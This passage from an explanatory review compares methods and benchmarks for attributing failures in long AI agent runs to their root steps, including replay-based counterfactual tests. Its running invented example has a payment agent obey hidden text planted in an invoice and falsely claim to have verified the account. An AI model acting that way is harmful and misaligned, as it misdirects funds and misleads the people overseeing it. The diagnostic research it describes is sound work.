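A random human-labelled sample also lets a company correct its judge's totals. Suppose the judge labels 30% of 1,000 failures as injections. On the human sample, it catches 70% of real injections (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of other failures (its false-positive rate).

Let p be the true share of injections, q the share the judge flags, s its sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The flagged failures consist of real injections that the judge caught and other failures that it flagged by mistake:

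$$q = ps + (1-p)f$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.30-0.10}{0.70-0.10} \approx 0.33$$

About 333 of the 1,000 failures were injections. The judge caught 233 of them, missed 100 and wrongly flagged 67 other failures. Its raw total of 300 is fairly close to 333 because the misses and false alarms partly cancel out, which won't always happen.

The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how well the judge's error rates are estimated. If the human sample contained 200 failures, the 95% interval for p would run from roughly 24% to 43%. The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity is close to the false-positive rate. If the judge had 40% sensitivity and a 25% false-positive rate, the same 30% of flags would also give 33%, but lowering the estimated false-positive rate to 20% would change the result to 50%.

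The error rates also have to be measured on failures like the ones being counted. A judge calibrated on short customer-service runs may miss a much larger share of injections in long coding runs. If the judge or its prompt changes, the error rates have to be measured again on a new sample.

When its error rates stay the same, a judge can show a trend even if many of its individual labels are wrong. With the rates above, a rise in flagged injections from 30% to 36% would mean the true share rose from 33% to 43%. The raw figures understate the change but move in the same direction. If the error rates differ between the two periods, that difference alone could produce the trend.

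Zhang and colleagues found some support for using judges this way. On the hand-built system in Who&When, all three procedures correctly picked the web-browsing agent as most often at fault, although they rarely found the right step. Two of the three also matched the human labels on the top two agents. The test is coarse, since it ranks only four agents and uses the same model for every procedure, but it suggests that a developer could use such counts to decide which agent to examine first.

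Group counts are less useful when a category is rare or the judge seldom detects it. If a judge detects only a tenth of unverified claims, each one it finds must be counted as about ten, and a few false alarms could make up most of the total.

Correcting the total doesn't correct the individual labels, either. Among the company's 1,000 failures, a flagged case has a 78% chance of being a real injection, and an unflagged case has a 14% chance. Those odds may be enough to justify paying to filter invoices, but someone deciding what happened in the misdirected payment would still have to read its record.

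## Finding the cause in runs too long for one reading

A record of several hundred steps is hard to search even when it fits into a single prompt. A judge may stop at a plausible error and miss an earlier step that explains the failure better. Newer methods therefore select parts of the record and examine them closely before naming a cause.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues built LongRCA Bench to test such methods. It contains 1,140 failed runs from software repair, terminal work, travel planning, consumer services and web tasks, with a median length of 145 steps. The root cause occurs a median of 48 steps before the end of the run, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps follow it.

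They compared six methods, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Three were the basic judging procedures from Who&When. The fourth, ECHO, organises the record at several levels of detail and has several judges vote. The fifth, FALAT, traces how steps depend on one another. The sixth, their own RCTA, retrieves passages and compares them. They also tried other models on a sample of 200 runs, 40 from each kind of task.

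| Method | Exact step, all runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Exact step, sample, GPT-5.6 Sol | Exact step, sample, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 7.6% | 17.0% | 11.0% |
| Step by step | 5.3% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Binary search | 3.4% | 15.5% | 12.0% |
| ECHO | 13.2% | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| FALAT | 2.8% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| RCTA | 24.1% | 30.0% | 31.5% |

The best of the five existing methods found 13.2% of the root steps, low even compared with the 40% rate at which trained people chose the same step.

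The existing methods also did badly at naming the responsible role, getting it right in 19.0% to 27.5% of runs. Always naming the role most often labeled responsible in each kind of task would have been right in 40.3% of runs. RCTA was right in 51.1%.

With the same model, the five existing methods found 30.4% to 36.4% of the steps in Who&When, where the median run has ten steps. Length alone may not explain the gap, because the two datasets also differ in their tasks, how the agents work together and what counts as a step.

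Comparing runs of the same kind shows the effect of length more clearly. Among the travel-planning runs, a single reading found 10.1% of root steps in the third of records with the least text and 1.3% in the third with the most. All six methods did worse on the longer texts. The number of steps after the root had no consistent effect on accuracy in these runs, so the amount of text to search seems to matter more than how early the error occurred.

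### Retrieving the relevant steps

Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA) first splits the record into segments of at most 80 new steps and, where possible, no more than 32,000 characters. Each segment after the first also includes up to five steps from the previous one. The model summarises each segment and lists the steps that may have contributed to the failure. Another call then arranges the summaries into an outline of the whole run.

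RCTA then fetches the original text of up to 80 listed steps. A summary can leave out the detail that makes a step wrong, such as whether a hotel price is for one night or two.

RCTA also looks for the instructions behind those steps. If an agent was carrying out or checking work, RCTA fetches the most recent message that assigned work to that agent. The judge then compares that message with what the agent did to decide whether the instruction or the agent introduced the error.

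In the software-repair run with the incomplete request for a new parser, RCTA selected that request with each of four models. None of the other five methods selected it with any of the models.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested the parts of RCTA on the 200-run sample. The retrieved text included the root step in 63% of runs, but RCTA named that step in only 28%. In at least 35% of runs, then, the judge was given the root step but did not choose it, so better retrieval would not have helped in those runs.

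Fetching the instructions helped only when an instruction was the root cause. In 41 such runs, accuracy was 51.2% with the instructions and 24.4% without them. In 39 other runs that also contained instructions, accuracy was 28.2% either way. RCTA's judge applies the same rule about faulty instructions as the benchmark's annotators, so part of RCTA's advantage could disappear under another definition of root cause.

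RCTA's answers also vary between attempts. When it diagnosed the same 30 runs three times, its accuracy was 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%. Any two attempts gave the same step only 50% to 57% of the time, so a developer would have good reason to run RCTA more than once on a single failure.

### Searching again for unread evidence

Continual Search, by Raj and colleagues at Scale AI, leaves the record on disk and gives the judge tools to open and search it. After the judge's first diagnosis, three further prompts tell it to challenge its conclusion and look for evidence it has not examined. In a control condition, the judge starts from the same first diagnosis, but the later prompts only ask it to reconsider and verify its answer.

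They also collected MegaRCA-Mix, a set of 50 human-labelled failures with a median record length of 286,000 tokens. The records include configuration files, system logs and grader output as well as the trajectory. The judge has to classify the first consequential error, including which component was at fault, rather than give a step number.

The table below gives scores after the first diagnosis, after the control prompts and after Continual Search, in that order. Each benchmark has its own scoring, so scores are comparable only within a row.

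| Records | Median tokens | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 286,000 | 0.471, 0.479, 0.608 | 0.356, 0.569, 0.569 |
| TRAIL | 100,000 | 0.482, 0.488, 0.543 | 0.429, 0.459, 0.494 |
| TELBench (research agents) | 39,000 | 0.091, 0.091, 0.152 | 0.182, 0.212, 0.242 |
| AGENTRX (retail runs) | 7,200 | 0.414, 0.379, 0.379 | 0.310, 0.345, 0.241 |
| Who&When (short logs) | 2,400 | 0.373, 0.349, 0.349 | 0.516, 0.492, 0.437 |

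On MegaRCA-Mix, Opus 4.8 improved a good deal when told to search, but hardly at all with the control prompts, which told it to reconsider. It had looked at 70.5% of the types of evidence by the end of its first diagnosis. The search prompts raised this to 98.5% and the control prompts to 75.6%, which suggests that reading new material caused the improvement. But GPT-5.5 improved just as much with the control prompts, so reconsidering its answer may have been enough for that model.

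The result on TRAIL is better supported because Raj and colleagues repeated it. Continual Search beat the control in all four separate runs with Opus 4.8, by 0.021 to 0.064. On TELBench, which has only 33 records, the gain for Opus 4.8 is two more correct answers.

The extra prompts did not improve results on short logs, and some results got worse. On Who&When, GPT-5.5's correct answers fell from about 65 out of 126 to 55. Raj and colleagues suggest that the judge had already read nearly everything, so the extra prompts only pressured it to change its answer.

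The method also has an upper limit. In the largest third of the records in MegaRCA-Mix and TELBench, Opus 4.8 scored no higher after four turns than after one. It may have needed more turns, or finding the evidence may no longer have been the main difficulty.

On TRAIL, Continual Search raised the cost of a diagnosis with Opus 4.8 from $1.59 to $3.43. A majority vote among four independent diagnoses, which does not help when they share the same mistake, cost $6.52 and scored 0.430, below a single diagnosis.

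### Tracing how an error spread

An error often makes many later steps look wrong, and dependency graphs are one way to separate the error from its effects. *FALAT* first gives the model the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer, but not the steps of the run. The model then writes down how a sound attempt should proceed. This keeps the judge from accepting a mistaken plan because of the agent's own reasoning.

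FALAT then summarises the run at three levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps. For pairs of these steps, the model labels whether the later step builds on the earlier one, repeats it, corrects it, introduces a new error or is unrelated to it. Another label marks a step whose output went unused.

In the invented payment run, the payment submitted at step 17 builds on the false account copied at step 9. If the model labelled that link correctly, FALAT would trace the error at step 17 back to step 9. The claim at step 10 to have verified is a new error, so it would remain a candidate.

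At most three candidates go on to the next stage. For each one, the judge assesses whether the step introduced the error and whether correcting it, and letting later steps adapt, would have led to the right answer. It prefers the earliest candidate that passes, then compares that candidate with up to two steps on either side. The judge predicts the effect of each correction without rerunning the agent.

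FALAT's best step accuracy on Who&When was 46.0% for short logs, using MiniMax 2.5, and 29.1% for long logs, using DeepSeek V3.2. The summaries contributed more than the dependency labels. With GPT-5.4-Mini, removing the three levels of summaries lowered accuracy on short logs from 42.0% to 31.7%, while removing the labels lowered it to 37.3%.

On LongRCA Bench, FALAT with DeepSeek-V4-Flash found only 2.8% of steps, fewer than any other method. The low score was partly due to the model, since FALAT found 11% to 18% with four other models on the 200-run sample. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FALAT found at least 30% on Who&When. FALAT summarises each stretch of the record separately and can miss links between distant stretches, which probably lowers its accuracy more in longer runs.

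*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method called CHIEF. It divides the run into subtasks and writes a goal and acceptance criteria for each. It then works backward through the subtasks to find any that missed their criteria, and narrows the search to an agent and a step. It does not count errors that the system later corrected.

CHIEF uses worked solutions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of tasks for AI assistants, to write the subtasks and criteria. The tasks in Who&When come from the same collections, so the solutions may help more there than with a company's own agent.

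In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) criticise graph-based methods, including CHIEF and AgentTrace, for treating a connection between steps as a sign of responsibility. A step that introduced an error may be connected to the final answer even though the agent repaired the error before answering.

### Checking rules and following repairs

AGENTRX, a method by Barke and colleagues, turns part of the search for the cause into a series of checks. A model reads the tool descriptions and any written policy, and derives rules that should hold throughout the run. At each step, it adds rules based on the task and what has happened so far.

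Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test of whether the agent followed it. Ordinary code can run some of these tests, such as checking that a tool call includes every required value. A language model runs the tests that involve meaning.

In one retail run, an agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AGENTRX generated a rule that the number must match the tool's response, recounted the options and recorded a violation. Its log lists every violation with its step and supporting evidence. A judge reads the log alongside the trajectory and chooses the first violation sufficient to explain the failure, but the judge can overrule the log.

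The log is useful even if the judge chooses the wrong entry, because each violation is a specific claim that a developer can check. The method's weakness is that a rule may flag a later step than the one where the error occurred. In the payment run, a sensible rule would require a matching register lookup before any payment. The agent breaks that rule at step 17, although the false account first appeared at step 9. A rule requiring a recorded lookup for every claim of verification would flag step 10. To catch the planning error at step 3, the model would have to generate a rule about what the plan must contain.

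Long runs also contain many violations that do not matter. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every local error in 50 failed runs, and they found 381, more than seven per run. Each run had one critical error. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the other errors, and another 6.6% went unrepaired but had no further effect. The annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, so these shares are approximate.

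Qi and colleagues' method, TRAJDEBUG, follows each error from its introduction to its repair, if there was one. It discards any suspected error for which the model does not quote both the agent's mistaken words and the instruction or observation they contradict. It then groups repeated signs of the same error and looks for evidence that the agent corrected it.

An error remains a candidate if it led to something irreversible or was still affecting the run at the end. A repaired error also remains a candidate if the repair took more than half of the run, since the agent may have had too few steps left to finish. A final judge picks the root cause from these candidates.

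In one case, an airline customer with a $200 budget wanted an upgrade to business class. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight for $152, although the airline's policy required the same class on both flights. The booking system charged for two upgrades, the payments failed, and the agent kept trying other ways to pay until it handed the customer to a human.

TRAJDEBUG found 15 signs of error in this 49-step run and grouped them into nine errors, four of which remained candidates for the root cause. The earliest was at step 13, where the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. The judge chose step 25 because the upgrade would have been impossible even if the agent had included the fee. The human annotators had also chosen step 25.

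Qi and colleagues compared methods on seven sets of failures. With the same model, Qwen3-235B, TRAJDEBUG averaged 34.1% accuracy and a single prompt averaged 25.7%. AGENTRX averaged 23.1% and CHIEF 18.8%, so their extra stages did not help overall. On 86 long software-repair runs, TRAJDEBUG found 21 root steps, compared with 15 for the best single-prompt models.

TRAJDEBUG's accuracy depends heavily on how it shortens the record. It keeps nearby steps in full and shortens distant ones more the further away they are. When Qi and colleagues instead cut long records off at a fixed length, the later stages could not make up for the missing evidence, and accuracy on customer-service runs fell from 52.8% to 20.0%, well below the 42.8% that a single prompt achieved.

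### Training a model to find the step

A smaller model trained for the task can avoid most of these repeated calls. AgenTracer, an eight-billion-parameter model, was trained on artificially created failures. *FALAT* reports that AgenTracer found 37.3% of the steps that caused failures in Who&When's short logs and 20.7% in its long ones. Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, found 5.6% and 3.5% with a direct prompt. But errors inserted to create training data may be more clear-cut than those agents make on their own.

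Human labels avoid that problem but take a lot of work. The dataset of Rahman and colleagues required checking every step of more than 2,000 runs, which few developers could do for their own agent. Rahman and colleagues also trained their model to find the first mistake, which may not be the root cause because the agent may have repaired it.

Yeh and colleagues train only on successful runs, so no one has to label errors. The model learns what normal progress looks like, but it might mistake an unusual, sound approach for an error. Another option is to train on failed runs without step labels. The model must then infer which steps mattered, and it could attribute failures to steps that are merely common in difficult tasks.

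### Cost and changing rankings

No study compares all these approaches with the same budget. Their designs still give a rough idea of the work involved.

| Approach | What it needs | Work per diagnosis | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (RCTA) | The record, ideally with clearly marked instructions between agents | One call per segment plus two, so at least eight for an average LongRCA record | The judge sees the root step but chooses another |
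| Repeated search (Continual Search) | The record as searchable files | About 2.2 to 2.6 times the cost of one diagnosis on TRAIL | The judge abandons a correct answer when there is little left to read |
| Dependency graphs (FALAT, CHIEF) | The task and agents' roles, plus worked solutions for CHIEF | Several calls for each part of the run | A missed or wrong link leads the search away from the source |
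| Rule checking (AGENTRX) | Tool descriptions and any written policy | New rules at every step, with model calls for some checks | No rule covers the error, or the violation appears later |
| Error tracking (TRAJDEBUG) | The record | About two calls per step, plus the later stages | An early stage discards the root |
| Trained models | Suitable training runs, often with labels | Little after training | The model does badly on unfamiliar kinds of run |

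At about two calls per step, TRAJDEBUG would need roughly 300 calls for a run of 145 steps. Many of these would be short, so comparing call counts overstates the difference in price from RCTA. For an occasional serious failure, the expense hardly matters. A company diagnosing thousands of routine failures might prefer a trained model or a single judge, and save the longer methods for cases where the first answer looks doubtful.

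Published accuracy is an unreliable guide to choosing a method, because rankings change between benchmarks and reruns of the same method give different scores. CHIEF's developers report that it found 52.0% of steps in Who&When's short logs and 29.3% in long ones. When Qi and colleagues reran it, it found 41.3% and 19.0%. *FALAT* reports reruns with three models in which CHIEF found 27.0% to 37.3% in short logs and 10.3% to 17.0% in long ones. Different models probably explain some of this variation, and developers tend to know best how to make their own method work.

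On short logs, the choice of model can matter more than the choice of method. In tests by Raj and colleagues, GPT-5.5's first answer was right for 51.6% of the short Who&When logs, which was above FALAT's best result with an older model. The method mattered more on the 200 long runs from LongRCA Bench, where RCTA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 27.0% of root steps and a single reading by GPT-5.6 Sol found 17.0%.

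Benchmarks also differ in the kinds of failure they contain. LongRCA Bench and the dataset of Qi and colleagues both include failures on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems. The LongRCA Bench failures came from a team of three agents, in which one agent diagnosed the problem and instructed another. RCTA compares instructions with actions, which suits that arrangement, and it found 38.3% of the root causes of these failures. The runs collected by Qi and colleagues came from a different agent system, OpenHands, so TRAJDEBUG's score of 24.4% on them does not show that it is the weaker method.

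Methods with similar scores can succeed on different failures. Depending on the model, RCTA missed 27 to 40 roots that at least one of the other five methods found on the 200-run sample. Someone investigating an important failure could therefore use two or three methods to shortlist steps, then rerun the agent with each step corrected to see which correction changes the outcome.

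## Testing a suspected cause by changing it and rerunning

One way to test a diagnosis is to correct the suspected step and run the agent again. A successful rerun doesn't confirm the diagnosis on its own, because agents behave differently from one run to the next and the second run might have succeeded without the correction.

To measure how unstable outcomes can be, Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs by multi-agent systems on web tasks, three times each with the same settings. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, even though the model's temperature was set to zero to make its output as repeatable as possible.

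Failures can also disappear on a rerun that changes nothing. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) looked for tasks that an agent failed in at least two of three attempts. Their strongest agent had only three such failures. When they restarted those runs partway through and repeated the agent's own action, the agent succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time.

A rerun can also pass without fixing the original problem. One of Luan and colleagues' tasks asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. Neither the original run nor the reruns obtained the weather data. In one rerun, the agent still answered 30%, acknowledging that it had relied on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer.

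### Replaying the run up to the suspected step

A full rerun changes the suspected step and everything before it. Luan and colleagues built SymTrace to keep the earlier steps fixed. During the original run, it logs every request to a model or tool, the response, and the order in which they occurred.

SymTrace replays the run by restarting the agents' own software from the same initial state. Each time the software calls a model or tool, SymTrace checks the request against the log and returns the recorded response. If the request differs from the recorded one, the replay stops. At the suspected step, SymTrace can add a repair instruction to the request before sending it to the live model, and everything after that runs live.

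Luan and colleagues first reran the 536 human-labelled failures in SymFail without any repair instruction. Full reruns reproduced the failure in 67.97% of attempts, and replays up to the labelled step did so in 80.78%. A language model judged whether two failures were the same. An audit of 72 of its verdicts confirmed five errors, all reproductions it had missed.

Replay can't reproduce every failure, because the model may write something different at the suspected step and outside services may respond differently. In one case, Wikipedia responded normally to the original request but rejected the same request during the replay because it had received too many requests.

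In 71% of the failures, SymTrace replayed only two or three events before going live, and it improved on full reruns by 9.8 percentage points. When it replayed nine or more events, the improvement was 25.7 points. Replay should therefore help most when the suspected step comes late in a long run.

### Separating the step from the hint

Luan and colleagues then compared ways of repairing the same 536 failures.

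| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the whole task | 3 | 6.90% |
| Restart and ask the agent to reflect on its earlier answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Restart with general advice from a critic | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to a random step and add a general instruction | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step and add a general instruction | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay to a suspicious step and add a specific instruction | 1 | 20.15% |

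A set of rules and a judge chose the suspicious step by looking for symptoms such as a repeated action or an unresolved error. This may not have been the step that the human annotators labelled, so the result doesn't test their labels.

It also doesn't show that the suspicious step caused the failure. The instruction at that step included the kind of problem and evidence from the run, while the instruction at the random or last step was only to check the task requirements and correct any issue. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could come from the choice of step, the more specific instruction, or both. Separating the two would require giving the general instruction at the suspicious step and the specific one at a random step.

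The comparison also lacks a group that regenerated the suspicious step with no instruction at all. Some of the 20.15% might have recovered anyway.

Canale and Soulis include a control for spontaneous recovery. They showed 13 language models 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office and asked each model for one replacement action at one step. They then restored the environment to the state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue, five times over. As a control, which they call a placebo, they restarted five times at the same step with the agent's original action. The score for replacing action a with a′ at step t is

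$$\hat{\rho}(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a)$$

where Y is 1 for a successful continuation and 0 for a failed one. Corrections from the best-scoring model, Grok 4.7, led to success 55.8% of the time. Subtracting the control left an improvement of 51.3 points.

The control has to restart at the same step as the correction, because the chance of recovery depends on the starting point. When Canale and Soulis repeated the agent's own action at random steps of these runs, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. When they repeated its first irreversible action, such as a refund, it succeeded only 3.5% of the time, partly because they had selected runs that rarely recovered from that point.

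One 44-step run failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Rewriting the email at step 43 led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of five with the agent's original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund amount at step 42. None of the five continuations with its correction succeeded, while three of the five with the original refund did, so the correction probably did harm.

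### Testing each attempt within a run

*DoVer* applies the same idea to runs in which the agents attempt the task several times. A language model splits the log wherever the agents made a new plan, then suggests a possible mistake in each attempt. It turns each suggestion into an edit to the coordinating agent's plan or to one of its instructions. DoVer restores the state saved before that point, makes the edit and runs the agents from there three times.

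The main tests used GPT-4o on web and file tasks. The table combines three sets of tasks with 234 edited attempts in total.

| Verdict on the suspected mistake | Rule | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of three reruns succeed | 49 |
| Partially validated | Fewer succeed, but at least two follow the edit and make more than 20% extra progress | 16 |
| Refuted | Fewer succeed, and at least two follow the edit without that much progress | 46 |
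| Inconclusive | Any other result, often because the agents did not follow the edit | 123 |

In one refuted case, the language model had blamed a web-browsing agent for failing to find a data file that the agent had already opened. When told to open the file, the agent did so and still failed.

An inconclusive result can point to a missing tool. One edit required the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, which it had no tool to do. After the researchers added one and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer's edits solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

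A validated verdict could be due to chance, because DoVer compares the edited runs with the original failure rather than with unedited restarts from the same point. If an unedited restart would succeed 30% of the time, at least two of three would succeed about 22% of the time. A refuted verdict isn't conclusive either, since the edit may have corrected a real error while another error still caused the task to fail.

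### Making training labels with replay and planted errors

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reruns to label training data automatically. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, receives a failed run and the correct solution to the task. It proposes a small correction to one step at a time, starting with the first, and the agents continue from the corrected step. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label.

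The search tries each step only once, so a lucky restart at a harmless earlier step can produce the wrong label.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also planted errors in successful runs. They changed the action at a randomly chosen step and let the agents continue. If the run then failed, they kept it and labeled the changed step as the cause. This assumes that the run would have succeeded without the change, which is a strong assumption given how many of Luan and colleagues' reruns failed with nothing planted. *VERSE* (2026) requires the unmodified run to succeed again in a replay before a fault is planted in it.

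*Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, creates each failure by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then planting an error. Its developers object to regenerating the whole run, as AgenTracer does, because the steps before the planted error can then change too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) note in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody has reported how often those earlier steps change.

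Even a precisely planted error may not resemble a natural one. It follows steps from a successful run, so the task is one the agent could solve. Natural failures, by contrast, often contain several errors, as Qi and colleagues found. Planted and natural errors may also differ in position: *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) planted errors at uniformly random steps, whereas the decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early. To allow for this, the paper's experiments include subsets of the planted failures with errors concentrated in different parts of the run.

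A planted error can be detectable from its wording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that scores steps by the words they contain. The classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%.

Part of the classifier's drop between planted and natural errors may come from the tasks, since every coding failure in the test had a planted error and most of the other failures had natural ones. The difference was 45.7 points across all failures but 12.5 points among the 68 failures outside coding, where the interval included zero.

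A larger test used 468 failures from tasks outside coding. A classifier based on words found more of the planted errors than one based only on the structure of each step (64.2% versus 44.6%), but fewer of the natural errors (58.1% versus 63.1%).

A diagnostic method that does well on planted errors still needs testing on natural failures. Builders of planted datasets can follow *CatchBench* (2026), which requires each planted fault to match a documented kind of agent failure. It also rejects a dataset if a detector can easily find the errors by looking only for traces of the planting.

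### Ranking actions across repeated runs

Reruns can be useful even when nobody changes a step. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents FAMAS, a method that reruns a failed task 20 times and looks for actions that are common in the failures and rare in the successes. Programmers use the same idea, called spectrum-based fault localization, to find faulty code by checking which parts of a program failing tests execute.

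A language model first converts each log into a list of agents, actions and resulting states, and groups the entries that mean the same thing. FAMAS then scores each entry. Leaving out its adjustments for repeated actions and for how active each agent is, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n_f}{F} + \frac{n_f}{n_f+n_s}\right)$$

Here F is the number of failed runs, and n_f and n_s are the numbers of failed and successful runs that contain the entry.

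Suppose the invented payment task fails in 12 of 21 runs, counting the original. The agent copies the false account in all 12 failures and in one successful run, where it later corrects the mistake. Copying the account scores ½(12/12 + 12/13), or 0.96. The agent opens the invoice in all 21 runs, so that step scores ½(12/12 + 12/21), or 0.79.

The missing register check gets no score because FAMAS ranks only actions that occurred. The method also needs some successful runs. If every rerun fails, n_s is zero and the second fraction equals 1 for every action in the failed run, so the formula can only give higher scores to actions that occur often.

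On Who&When, FAMAS found the right action in 29.35% of failures and the right agent in 57.61%. It found the right action more often, in 41.38% of failures, on the long logs from the hand-built system. A diagnosis took 105 minutes on average. The ranking shows only that an action tends to accompany failure, so a high-ranking action still needs to be tested by changing it and rerunning. For example, an agent may repeat a search many times because it has already gone wrong.

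### A controlled test of the misdirected payment

A sound test needs a comparison between restarts that differ only in the suspected cause:

1. Decide in advance what to change and what counts as success.
2. Replay the recorded run up to the suspected step, and check that an unchanged replay matches the original.
3. Restart many times from that point with the change and equally often without it. If the agent regenerates the step in one group, it should do so in the other.
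4. If the change includes a hint, test a general hint at the same step and the specific hint at a different step.
5. Compare the success rates with their intervals, and read some of the successful runs to see why they succeeded.

Step 3 of this procedure needs a slightly different control from the one Canale and Soulis use, which repeats the agent's original action. Their control suits a test that replaces one action with another. If the test instead changes the agent's information and lets it decide again, the control should also let it decide again.

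In the payment case, an investigator could connect the agent to a test version of the payment tool and count a run as successful if the money would go to the account in the register. The following counts are invented.

| Restart point and change | Successes in 50 runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 9, no change | 8 | 16% | 8% to 29% |
| Step 9, agent told to check its work | 15 | 30% | 19% to 44% |
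| Step 9, hidden text removed from the invoice | 44 | 88% | 76% to 94% |
| Step 3, no change | 11 | 22% | 13% to 35% |
| Step 3, register check added to the plan | 46 | 92% | 81% to 97% |

Removing the hidden text raises the success rate by 72 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 55 to 82. The general reminder raises it by 14 points, but the interval runs from −3 to 30, so the reminder may have no effect. Giving the agent another try or asking it to be careful therefore doesn't fully explain the large improvement.

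Adding the register check at step 3 raises the rate by 70 points compared with an unchanged restart from the same step. The unchanged restart is needed as a control because restarting at step 3 also gives the agent another chance at every later step. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) calls this problem the run-forward confound.

Either change would probably have prevented the loss, so the experiment doesn't identify a single root cause. Choosing one still depends on how "root cause" is defined.

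Fewer reruns would leave much more doubt. If four of five runs succeeded with the change and one of five succeeded in the control, the difference would be 60 percentage points, but its interval would run from about zero to 83. Five reruns per failure can be enough to compare diagnostic models over many failures, as Canale and Soulis do, but are seldom enough to establish the cause of a single failure.

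### How a rerun can mislead

A restored run may differ from the original even when the saved states look identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this by replacing the model with a fixed program and using tools that sometimes failed at random. They restored each of 24 saved states five times. The restored runs from each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

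The saved state omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. Saving that position too removed the differences. Comparing restored copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem, and neither would checking final grades, which never changed.

State outside the agent's software is harder to restore. Luan and colleagues point out that replaying a recorded message that a file was saved does not create the file. Their repair experiment included all 536 failures, whether or not the missing state mattered. In the payment case, testing whether the agent could have acted on the warning at step 19 would require a simulated bank in which the transfer had already happened. If the test only replayed the confirmation, the agent might try to get back a payment that did not exist in the test.

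A hint can also give away the answer. Telling the agent the supplier's correct account number would probably save the run at any point before the payment, so if that hint worked at step 9, it would be little evidence that step 9 caused the failure. AgenTracer has a similar risk because the model proposing corrections has access to the solution, although it is instructed not to reveal the whole answer. Canale and Soulis limit the risk by discarding free-text explanations, so a model can help the agent only with an action, such as opening a document the agent had overlooked.

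Some repairs prevent the failure without correcting the original error. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy or correcting the refund would work, and their benchmark accepts either repair. In the payment case, having a person approve every transfer at step 17 could stop the fraud, but the agent would still obey hidden text in invoices. The company might reasonably add these approvals, but it would need to test the agent on other invoices with planted text before concluding that it had fixed the weakness.

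## Measuring how much each step lowered the chance of success

The controlled test of the payment restarted the agent at two suspected steps. Restarting it at many steps of a failed run, without changing anything, gives a curve of how its chance of success fell during the run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured such curves for software agents and used them to check the steps that judges had named as first mistakes.

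### Prefix values and responsibility shares

Let h_t be the history of a run up to and including step t, and let B be the maximum number of steps. The prefix value is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there with the steps it has left:

$$V(h_t) = P(\text{success} \mid h_t,\; B-t \text{ steps left})$$

Before the first step, V is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, p. At the end of a failed run, V is 0. The drop at step t and the step's responsibility share are

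$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\Delta_t}{p}$$

The shares of a failed run of T steps always sum to one, because every value between the first and the last is subtracted once and added once:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t = \frac{V(h_0)-V(h_1)+V(h_1)-\dots-V(h_T)}{p} = \frac{p-0}{p} = 1$$

A step that improves the agent's chances has a negative share, so the other shares can add up to more than 100%.

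The drop compares the agent's action with what the same agent does on average from that point, not with the best possible action. If the agent would make the same mistake in nearly every attempt, V is already low before the step and hardly changes after it.

Suppose the agent making the invented payment is more reliable than the one in the controlled test and pays the right account in 80% of attempts. The values below are also invented, and V stays constant between the listed steps.

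| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Drop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.80 | | |
| 3: plan without the register check | 0.60 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 9: false account copied | 0.30 | 0.30 | 37.5% |
| 10: false claim of verification | 0.05 | 0.25 | 31.25% |
| 17: payment submitted | 0 | 0.05 | 6.25% |

Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the loss, and erosion otherwise. The largest share here is 37.5%, so this failure is erosion. For real runs, they calculate the shares from a smoothed curve that can only fall, because random ups and downs would otherwise make almost every failure look like erosion.

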